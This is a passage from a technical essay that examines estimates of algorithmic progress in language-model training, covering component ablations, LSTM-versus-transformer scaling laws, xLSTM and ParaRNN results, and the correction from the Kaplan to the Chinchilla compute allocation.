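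Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. If a mechanic put a Ford Model T's engine into a modern car, the engine might run much worse than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't suit it. Someone who swapped only the engine would overestimate how much engines had improved, and would make the same mistake with the brakes or the gearbox. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, similarly interprets the result as a sign that the old and new transformers were each a package of components that worked particularly well together. Another possible cause is that an older component in an ablation runs with settings chosen for the modern network. Gundlach and colleagues retuned the learning rate for each version, but that is only one of many settings.

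Multiplying gains from separate ablations can therefore overstate total progress. The gains would multiply exactly if each new component were added to the previous best system and measured at the same loss, because each measurement would begin where the last one ended. Published papers rarely build on each other this way. They use different baselines, model sizes and datasets, so their gains can't necessarily be combined.

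How much the gains overlap is less certain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from scaling laws fitted to models of many sizes, which Gundlach and colleagues preferred for consistency with their later scaling experiments. They report in a footnote that individual training curves give 2.7 for the modern transformer over the Retro Transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. The single-component gains also come from individual curves, so 2.7 is the fairer number to compare with 3.55. Using 2.7, the combined changes produce 78 percent of the predicted gain on a log scale, compared with 23 percent using 1.33.

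There are two further reasons to doubt the 1.33 figure. First, the fits use only results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, but the modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at around 10¹⁵, so the figure depends on extending the fitted lines below the data. Second, moving normalization back to its old position alone raises the compute needed by 87 percent. If reverting everything raises it by only 33 percent, the other old components must together improve a network with the old normalization. That could happen, but the overlap implied by 2.7 is more plausible.

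### The nanoGPT experiments

Sanderson and colleagues found even less overlap, though with a different set of components. They trained nanoGPT, a compact public version of GPT-2, in the two sizes described earlier (about 50 million and 110 million parameters). Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They divided 50,000 by the number of steps a modified model needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss.

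They tested three changes that they class as compute-independent: layer normalization (compared with none), rotary encoding, and FlashAttention. FlashAttention organizes the attention calculation so that a GPU spends less time moving data.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
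| Product of the three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together, measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |

In both models, the measured gain from combining the changes is only about 5 percent below the product of their individual gains. Sanderson and colleagues take the combination's good performance as a sign that the changes may reinforce one another, but reinforcement would put the combined gain above the product.

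They and Josephson emphasize the combined gain of about 3.5 in the smaller model, but the gain in the larger one was 1.8. A gain that halves when the model roughly doubles in size doesn't fit the label "compute-independent" well, and if it kept shrinking, these changes would add little to a large training run. However, the three changes together lowered the final loss by 0.14 in the smaller model and by 0.26 in the larger one, which suggests the opposite trend. The experiment can't establish a trend in either direction, because it covered only two model sizes and its runs stopped well short of the 600,000 or so steps that full-size nanoGPT takes to converge.

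A more serious problem is that the reported gains and losses contradict each other for the two changes that Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent. The gains in the larger model are below 1 (0.96 for sparse attention and 0.93 for multi-query attention), but the same table gives their lowest losses as 3.418 and 3.535, against 3.542 for the unmodified model. By their definition, a model that gets below the target loss within 50,000 steps must have a gain of at least 1, so either the losses or the gains are wrong. If the losses are right, sparse attention did better at the larger size than its reported gain implies, which would strengthen the case that its benefit grows with scale.

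A different limitation is that measures based on FLOP show almost no gain from FlashAttention, which speeds up training while leaving the number of arithmetic operations almost unchanged. It cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes in the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger. For a developer who pays for GPUs by the hour, it saves much more money than SwiGLU does.

### How Sanderson and colleagues classified inventions

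The team classified inventions as compute-dependent or compute-independent mainly by reading the literature, and the experiments played only a small part. According to Josephson's article for Epoch AI, the team followed successive generations of the same model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's BERT, Meta's LLaMA and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, assuming that training data would vary less within a family than between families. They picked out techniques that kept reappearing. If a technique appeared only in the largest models, they took this as a sign that it was compute-dependent.

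Adoption is weak evidence that a technique makes training more efficient, because developers adopt techniques for many reasons. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, put the training gain from multi-query attention at about 1.0, which means no gain. The technique instead speeds up text generation by a trained model, where it made one part of the process 12 times faster. They class it as compute-dependent because memory becomes a bigger problem in larger models. That reasoning is sensible for running models, but it doesn't help explain a fall in the compute needed to train them.

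Their estimates of the individual gains are also rough:

- For the transformer, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50, based on published translation results. The smaller version of the 2017 transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match or beat an older system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. This is a tiny training run by current standards, so a large part of the benefit was already available at modest scale.
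- For rotary encoding, the figure of 1.7 comes from two models with similar test scores, one of which had 110 million parameters and the other 65 million.
- For sparse attention, they give a range of 4.8 to 7. The lower figure multiplies a twofold saving in parameters by a 2.4-fold saving in time per step. Since a smaller model takes less time per step anyway, this seems to count part of the saving twice.
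- For layer normalization, the figure of 1.67 comes from an LSTM that needed only 60 percent as many training steps once it had the technique.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a plain LSTM with transformers that include layer normalization, a separate invention from 2016 that also works in LSTMs. Some of the roughly sixfold gain between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer may therefore come from layer normalization rather than the transformer itself.

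Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the most valuable inventions tend to be compute-dependent. Josephson adds that nearly all the compute-dependent advances they could find were the transformer and some of its derivatives. The conclusion is therefore based mostly on one invention and its derivatives, which are too few cases to support a general rule about valuable inventions.

### From 7.9-fold to 76-fold

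To estimate the total gain available to a small model, Gundlach and colleagues also counted three improvements they hadn't tested themselves. They estimated gains of about 2-fold from mixture of experts, up to 3-fold from better training data, and about 1.6-fold from better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain they measured gives a total of about 76-fold. The observational estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times as large.

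They had practical reasons for relying on other people's results. A mixture-of-experts model has to learn which parts of the network should handle each token while keeping the work evenly spread among them, which is difficult to set up in a very small model. Tokenizers are hard to compare by loss because loss is averaged per token, and different tokenizers split text into tokens differently.

The tokenizer estimate is probably too high. It comes from a study in which inefficient tokenization raised training costs by up to 68 percent. Byrnes suspects that this figure compares good practice with an extreme case, in which a tokenizer built from English text was used on several languages. As a more realistic comparison, Byrnes cites a benchmark in which GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer and a recent one differed in compression by 0 to 15 percent. Gundlach and colleagues consider the estimates for tokenizers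 and data highly uncertain and leave both out of their main reconstruction. Without them, the small-scale total falls to about 16 and the gap grows to about 1,400.

The estimate for mixture of experts may be too low, since Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7- to 11-fold. Their upper figure comes from comparing the GPU hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two large models that differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues prefer comparisons that hold compute equal, several of which found gains of about 2-fold or less. Even a 7-fold gain would raise the total only to about 265-fold, leaving a gap of about 80-fold.

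Multiplying these estimates assumes that the gains don't overlap, though they can, as just shown. If the added improvements overlap with each other or with the ones already measured, the true total for this list is below 76. The estimate of 22,000 is more uncertain. The slow end of the range in Ho and colleagues' preprint is a doubling about every 14 months. At that pace, nine years would bring only about a 200-fold gain, less than three times the total of 76. If their central estimate is roughly right, however, the remaining factor of 290 has to come from changes that aren't on the list or from gains that are larger in bigger training runs.

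### The techniques left out

Critics of the study have argued for the first of these explanations. Byrnes's post used the ablations to argue that progress in the core training algorithm had been slow, apart from the transformer and properly chosen settings. An online reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* (2026), objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. It lists untested techniques from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These include finer-grained mixtures of experts, a compressed form of attention, training models to predict several tokens at once, and Muon, a newer optimizer. The reply puts the gain from Muon alone at about 2-fold, similar to that of AdamW over SGD.

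One of the study's authors replied that both the study and the estimate it was meant to explain cover progress only up to the first half of 2023. The author considers Muon, the new forms of attention and reinforcement learning important, but they can't account for progress measured before they came into use. This rules out most of the examples. Some of the others wouldn't show up in training loss, because they extend the length of text a model can handle or improve its reasoning after the main training.

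The reply doesn't show that the study's list is complete for 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues don't say it is. They allow for a long tail of changes that are little known or poorly covered in the literature. They also didn't test inventions that went into the LSTM, though they cite a study in which many LSTM variants brought little benefit.

Many small improvements could in principle close the gap. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI companies regularly find compute-equivalent gains, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold. Getting from the total of 76 to 22,000 would take 31 more gains of 1.2-fold if they all multiplied fully. It would take about 40 if they overlapped as much as the four transformer components did on individual training curves, and about 140 with the much larger overlap implied by the figure of 1.33.

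Forty small improvements in eleven years is not absurd for a field of this size, but each would have to lower the loss, be combined with the others in practice, and be missing from the main published ablations. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, responded to the criticism by raising a rough guess for everything since 2018 other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, from between 3-fold and 5-fold to about 10-fold. The new guess covers the period to early 2026 and includes an extra factor of 2 for untested techniques.

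## Does the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grow with compute?

If missing inventions don't close the gap between 76 and 22,000, some gains must be much larger in large training runs than in the tiny models used in the ablations. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the main candidate. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If that trend continues up to the compute budgets of 2023, the transformer's gain grows from less than 10-fold to more than 1,000-fold.

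### Fixed memory and attention

The LSTM's fixed-size memory consists of two lists of numbers. At each token, the network multiplies every number in the main list by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds information from the new token. The factors differ, so old information fades at different rates. The other list is a filtered copy of the main one, which the network uses for its prediction and for the next step. In the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, each list had 384 numbers, so 768 numbers had to represent all the preceding text, however long.

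A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and then averages their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. The network doesn't have to compress the text before it is clear which details will matter.

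*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study of networks that combine attention with recurrence, gives an example from code. A program starts with a long list of zeros and ones, and a later line depends on the item at position 36. Attention can retrieve that item directly, but a recurrent network has to carry the whole list in its memory, and a long enough list won't fit. *Olmo Hybrid* cites earlier work that attributes most of the difference in loss between transformers and one modern family of recurrent networks to this kind of recall.

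Recurrent networks have an advantage in tracking something that changes step by step. If a program swaps the contents of five variables hundreds of times, an LSTM can update its memory after each swap. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track the contents through arbitrarily many swaps.

The LSTM's fixed memory explains why it might lose to a transformer, but not why it should fall further behind as compute grows, because a wider LSTM has a larger memory. However, memory grows more slowly than the rest of the network, since doubling the width doubles the memory but roughly quadruples the number of parameters in the recurrent layer.

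Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, which have more text before them. The paper also found that loss fell more steeply with position in the passage in larger models, which suggests that larger models get more out of distant text. If so, and if LSTMs are poor at using that text, the transformer's advantage should grow with model size. It should grow further when developers train on longer passages, although attention then also takes more compute.

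### The scaling experiment

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on C4, a large collection of web text, using the same tokenizer and 128-token sequences. Each model processed 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio used in the ablations, so that training would not stop before the model reached its most efficient point. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, a 2017 chip.

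The experiments compared an LSTM with two transformers. The modern transformer uses the newer components from the ablations, while the 2017-style Retro Transformer uses the older components. The LSTM mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017, just before transformers became dominant.

They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. At 11 widths between 32 and 256, they tried eight learning rates in short runs that used 5 percent of the recommended amount of data. They then fitted a formula for the best learning rate given the model's size and used it to set the rate in the full runs.

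For each design, they took the lowest loss that any model reached at each amount of compute and fitted a scaling law to those losses. They fixed the irreducible loss at 1.9 for all three designs. When they left it free, each fit gave a value close to 1.9.

| Network | Reducible loss at compute C | Reduction from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | 19% |
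| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | 19% |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | 14% |

The fitted lines for the two transformers have almost the same slope, and the LSTM's line is clearly flatter. As a result, the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer grows from 7.9-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29-fold in larger runs.

The transformer's exponent agrees with a 2024 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues, which found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 using the same tokenizer and slightly different data. They have no comparable check for the LSTM because they found very little research on how LSTMs scale.

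### From two exponents to a gain

The compute-equivalent gain follows directly from the two fits. Suppose a modern transformer trains with compute C, and an LSTM needs C′ to reach the same loss. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so it cancels, and the reducible losses must be equal:

39.7 × C′^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067)

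The gain is C′ divided by C:

gain = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

As in the earlier hypothetical example, the gain is smaller when the comparison starts from the old network's compute. It then grows only as compute to the power 0.28, or about 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The table shows both versions. The figures are calculated from the rounded fits, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

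| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the transformer uses this compute | Gain if the LSTM uses this compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 540 | 94 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 | 365 |

At the 2023 budget in the last row, the two versions differ by a factor of ten. An LSTM would need 3,600 times more compute to match a transformer trained with the full budget, while a transformer would need only 1/365 of that budget to match an LSTM trained with all of it.

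Gundlach and colleagues' main reconstruction compares the LSTM with the 2017-style transformer, not the modern one. They estimate a 352-fold gain from this step under the Kaplan allocation and multiply it by 3.7 to account for the later correction of that allocation, for a total of about 1,300-fold. The rounded fits for the 2017-style transformer give a gain of about 1,400-fold at the transformer's compute and 234-fold at the LSTM's, so the published figure evidently uses the transformer's compute.

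Their formal definition instead treats the gain as a function of the old algorithm's compute, which would make the figure about 234. But the published choice is the sensible one for explaining progress up to 2023, because developers used those budgets to train transformers.

### How far the lines reach

The experiment covers only a small part of the compute range in the table. The largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Since the fits leave out results below 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM's slope is estimated from roughly one order of magnitude of compute.

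Even the 29-fold gap is partly an extrapolation. The fitted lines reach it only when the LSTM uses roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, about ten times the compute of the largest LSTM run. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, where the LSTM results end, the rounded fits give about a 14-fold gap. The experiment therefore supports a widening gap only over a narrow range of compute.

The extrapolation to 2023 is far longer. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, which discusses the first version of the study, describes it as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". That figure is about right for the transformer. The LSTM trend has to extend more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run, because an LSTM would need about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

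Gundlach and colleagues give the LSTM's exponent as 0.067, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.001. If the fitted line keeps its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the exponent by 0.001 changes the gain from 3,600 to about 2,600 or 5,000. The interval reflects only how closely the results follow a straight line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the choice of data.

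To allow for such errors, they varied the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 percent in either direction. This changed their estimate of the total gain from all improvements from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. They kept the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value and changed the slope of the line through that point.

They also tried holding the coefficient constant at 39.7 and changing only the exponent. The total then ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. This range is so wide because holding the coefficient constant makes the line pivot at 1 FLOP, which also moves the part of the line that the experiment covers. With an exponent of 0.0605, for example, the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be about 0.9 higher than the fitted value. The data rule out errors of that size, so the range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold is more informative.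 That range is still only a scenario, since nothing shows that the true error is below 25 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues refitted the lines with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2, which changed the total much less than the exponents did.

The difference between the team's original and revised estimates may be a better guide to the uncertainty. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 ICML conference still gives the earlier total of 6,930-fold, while the revised paper gives 3,360-fold for the same period. This twofold difference is modest next to the range above, but it arose when the same team repeated the work using much the same method.

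The extrapolation also assumes straight lines, which may be wrong. If an LSTM's fixed memory limits large models more than small ones, its line will flatten and the transformer's true gain will be larger than the extrapolated one. If large LSTMs do better than the trend from small ones predicts, the gain will be smaller. Ho would like to see the experiment repeated at larger scale. He spoke to Gundlach and reports that the project was short of compute.

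### Was the LSTM at its best?

The LSTMs in the experiment had only one layer, while the transformers became deeper as they became wider, with 16 layers at a width of 256. Gundlach and colleagues checked the choice of one layer by also training two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a flatter slope. They cite other studies that also found one layer to be better in small models.

That check tests only whether a second layer would have helped, but the difference in depth also affects how each model's parameters are divided. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each model stores a table with a list of numbers for each token. In the largest LSTM, this table takes up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, it takes up less than half. Some of the difference in slope may therefore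 come from how the two networks were scaled up, not from the difference between recurrence and attention.

Imperfect tuning could also have flattened the LSTM's slope. The search for learning rates stopped at a width of 256, the width of the largest transformer. The LSTMs with widths from 288 to 384 used rates extrapolated from smaller models. If those rates were slightly wrong, they would have hurt the performance of the largest LSTMs, which affect the slope most.

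Training also limited how far back the LSTM could learn to use earlier text. Following the 2017 recipe, Gundlach and colleagues passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, a quarter of each sequence. This saves memory but makes it harder for the network to learn which early details to retain. They departed from the recipe in the LSTM's favour by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In a test with a small LSTM, removing it lowered the best loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

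Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, but nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that an extensive search at every size might find settings that improve the LSTM's scaling.

The short sequences, on the other hand, probably hurt the transformer. Attention's advantage shows up on tokens with a lot of preceding text, and no token in this experiment had more than 127 tokens before it. Practical models use sequences of thousands of tokens. If Kaplan and colleagues' result carries over, longer sequences would have increased the transformer's lead, though attention would also have required more compute.

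Researchers can at least study scaling with such short sequences. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced several essential results about language models using two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens. They didn't test LSTMs, so their work doesn't show whether the gap between transformers and LSTMs is the same in short and long contexts.

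### Do other studies find different slopes?

Earlier evidence mostly suggested that changes in architecture shift the scaling line without changing its slope. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had the same scaling exponent. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues compared several translation systems, including some that combined LSTM and transformer parts, and also found little difference in the exponent.

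Neither result directly contradicts the LSTM experiment, because both studies measured how loss falls with the amount of data, not with compute. Hestness and colleagues also compared two recurrent networks, both limited by a fixed memory. Bansal and colleagues' comparison is closer to the LSTM experiment, but the mixed system it tested still contains attention.

Several recent papers give theoretical reasons to expect similar slopes. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models. In their account, one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, another to the network's width, and a third to its depth. Architectural details change only the coefficients, which shifts the line without changing its slope.

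Other work traces the exponents to the training text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses only statistical properties of the text to predict how fast loss should fall with more data. The predicted exponent was between 0.172 and 0.198 for a collection of simple children's stories, and between 0.116 and 0.166 for Wikipedia text. Most of the exponents measured on transformers fell within or close to these ranges. Barkeshli and colleagues found that exponents changed steadily as they made the training text simpler, which also suggests that the exponents depend on the data.

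These accounts fit the finding that the modern and 2017-style transformers have nearly equal slopes. They are much less informative about the LSTM, because the experiments behind them used transformers. Liu and Gore's mechanism for depth, for example, relies on averaging across a transformer's many layers. A one-layer LSTM has no stack of layers to average across, so it could follow a different law even if Liu and Gore are right. They also suggest that networks outside the current class might scale better, so they don't regard the exponents as fixed for every design.

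Two experimental studies found that architecture matters. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks to predict speech signals, and Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformers had a steeper slope than the LSTMs. Droppo and Elibol also found the same irreducible loss for both designs, which supports using a single value in the language experiment. Their study is the closest independent match to Gundlach and colleagues' result, although sound differs from text in many ways.

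Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, training ten kinds of network, most of them alternatives to or variants of the transformer. They found that the networks scaled differently and that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. The ranking would have stayed the same if all ten had improved at the same rate with scale. The results make it plausible that switching architectures can change that rate, but they don't show how much it changed between LSTMs and transformers.

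### Old design or old form?

Newer recurrent networks allow a test at much larger scale. If recurrence itself causes the flatter slope, these networks should fall far behind transformers in runs close to the 2023 budget, but so far they haven't.

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM. Like the LSTM, xLSTM has a memory of fixed size, but it can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Like a transformer, it also has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and these alternate with its recurrent layers. The 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. This range includes the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation.

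xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every amount of compute Beck and colleagues tested. With 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. Beck and colleagues didn't subtract the irreducible loss, so these exponents can be compared with each other but not with those in the earlier experiment. If we take the exponents at face value, the transformer still has a slightly steeper slope. Its gain relative to xLSTM would grow by about 16 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4-fold growth relative to the old LSTM.

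The comparison may favour xLSTM somewhat. Beck and colleagues based the training recipe for both networks on one developed for xLSTM, and three of the five researchers work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM. The main runs also used sequences of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, though xLSTM still did better with 2,048 tokens. A biased recipe might explain a small lead, but it is unlikely to hide a several-hundred-fold disadvantage.

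The xLSTM has a different memory from the original LSTM, so its success could be due to a better recurrent design. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) stayed closer to the original in *ParaRNN*. They simplified an LSTM cell's recurrent connections so that each number in the memory depends only on its own previous values, then used the cell in place of attention in a modern transformer. They also added two components from Mamba, another recent recurrent design.

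Danieli and colleagues avoided the LSTM's slow token-by-token training by treating all the steps as one large system of equations. They started from a rough guess at the solution and corrected every step at once, and three rounds of correction were enough. The method was up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step calculation.

Danieli and colleagues' largest LSTM, with about 6.8 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 9.16, which was 4 percent lower than the 9.55 reached by a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Both followed the Chinchilla allocation, which implies about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the LSTM. At that compute, Gundlach and colleagues' fits predict that an LSTM's loss would be 0.57 higher than a modern transformer's, making its perplexity about 75 percent higher.

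The two studies used different data, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. More likely, most of the old LSTM's disadvantage at scale came from having a single layer and lacking the feed-forward layers and other surrounding parts of a modern network. Danieli and colleagues also changed the LSTM cell itself, which may account for some of the improvement. The LSTM and the transformer were closer on tests of language understanding, and the transformer scored higher on one test of common-sense reasoning, 61 percent against 58, so the result doesn't show that the LSTM is better.

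If attention and recurrence have complementary strengths, as *Olmo Hybrid* argues, the best network may still need both. The paper describes a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention layers with a modern kind of recurrent layer, and compares it with Olmo 3, a transformer of the same size. After the later stages of training, the hybrid did better in every main category of test. On a test of long texts, it scored 85 percent at 64,000 tokens, against 71 percent for the transformer, though part of this lead came from a newer method for extending the context.

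The old LSTM is still a legitimate baseline for the history of AI progress, because developers before 2017 didn't have the modern version. But the gain from moving to transformers then includes everything that changed along with attention, so crediting the whole gain, or its growth with compute, to a single invention is misleading. The transformer also brought many more layers, feed-forward layers between them, and components that keep such deep networks trainable. Some of these also work in recurrent networks, as ParaRNN shows.

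The transformer's most important contribution may be its parallel processing, which FLOP counts don't measure. Even if the right form of LSTM could have matched a transformer's performance with the same number of operations, it would have taken far longer to train on the same chips. Danieli and colleagues say this inefficiency is why the older networks fell out of favor.

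## How much came from correcting the balance between model size and data?

Gundlach and colleagues credit one scale-dependent change besides the transformer, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. They estimate that it made training 3.7 times more efficient at the 2023 compute budget. They calculated this gain from published formulas and did not train any networks to measure it.

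Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so doubling a model's size on a fixed compute budget halves the amount of text it can train on. A very small model can't make full use of the text, and a very large one trains on too little text to make full use of its parameters. The best size is in between, and developers need to know how it changes as compute budgets grow.

### Two rules

In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* proposed the first influential rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Under this rule, the Kaplan allocation, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With ten times more compute, a developer should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more text.

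In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer after training more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Under their rule, known as the Chinchilla allocation, parameters and tokens should grow about equally, so when compute grows tenfold, each should grow by a factor of roughly 3.2. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter.

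To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. The two models also differed in their optimizer and slightly in their tokenizer and data mix. In a cleaner test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.80 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than one with 4.74 billion, which was close to the size they took the Kaplan rule to recommend.

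### Why the first rule was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of their parameter counts. These tables make up much of a small model but very little of a large one. So as models grow, the counted parameters grow faster than the total, which makes the exponent for model size too high.

Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) showed that this could explain most of the disagreement. They used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate training for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, then left out the embedding parameters, as that study had. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving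 out the embeddings gave 0.74.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced the 2020 experiments and corrected them one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They started from the 2020 study's raw exponent of 0.88, which its authors had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for inefficient batch sizes. (A batch is the text a model processes between updates of its parameters.) On one of two datasets, the reproduction gave 0.84, and the corrections lowered it as follows:

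- Counting the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's output into predictions over the vocabulary, brought the exponent down to 0.71. In the smallest models, leaving this layer out had missed about 90 percent of the compute.
- Shortening the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, brought it to 0.60. The 2020 study used the same long warmup for every model. Small models had to train on extra text just to get through it, so they seemed to need more data than they did.
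- Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size brought it to 0.50. With the original batch size, the best small models made only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected another cause, that the 2020 study didn't match the learning rate decay to the length of each training run. Porian and colleagues found that fixing this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached 0.50 without decaying the learning rate.

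### From two rules to a gain

To turn the difference between the rules into a compute-equivalent gain, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Chinchilla's loss formula is true:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then suppose that a developer follows the Kaplan rule, which in their units is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these values into the loss formula gives the loss the developer would reach. The last step is to find how little compute could reach the same loss with the best division between N and D. According to the formula, that is

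C_best = 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5

The gain is the compute budget, C, divided by C_best, the compute the best allocation needs to reach the same loss. At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The limited model size adds 0.093 to the loss and the limited data adds 0.433, for a reducible loss of 0.526. The best allocation reaches that loss with about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 3.7.

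| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the Kaplan rule | Tokens under the Kaplan rule | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 0.312 | 0.626 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.093 | 0.433 | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 139 billion | 0.032 | 0.312 | 18 |

The gain depends on scale even though the network stays the same, unlike in the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The exponents that describe how the transformer benefits from more parameters (0.34) and more data (0.28) are identical under both rules. At about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the two rules recommend the same model and the gain is 1. With more compute, the gain grows because the Kaplan rule puts an increasing share of the budget into parameters when the shortage is in data. With less compute, it also grows, because the Kaplan rule makes models too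 small.

The last row is mostly hypothetical. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that its own formulas contradicted each other at very large scale, so the trends would have to break down by about 10²⁴ FLOP, within a factor of ten either way.

### Smaller gains from the same method

The calculation is sensitive to the constants in Chinchilla's formula, and the published ones are probably wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published formula fits them poorly. At the 2023 budget, the published constants imply a best ratio of about 64 tokens per parameter, while constants refitted to the reconstructed data imply about 20, in line with the other two methods in the Chinchilla study. The refitted constants give a gain of 2.4 at that budget.

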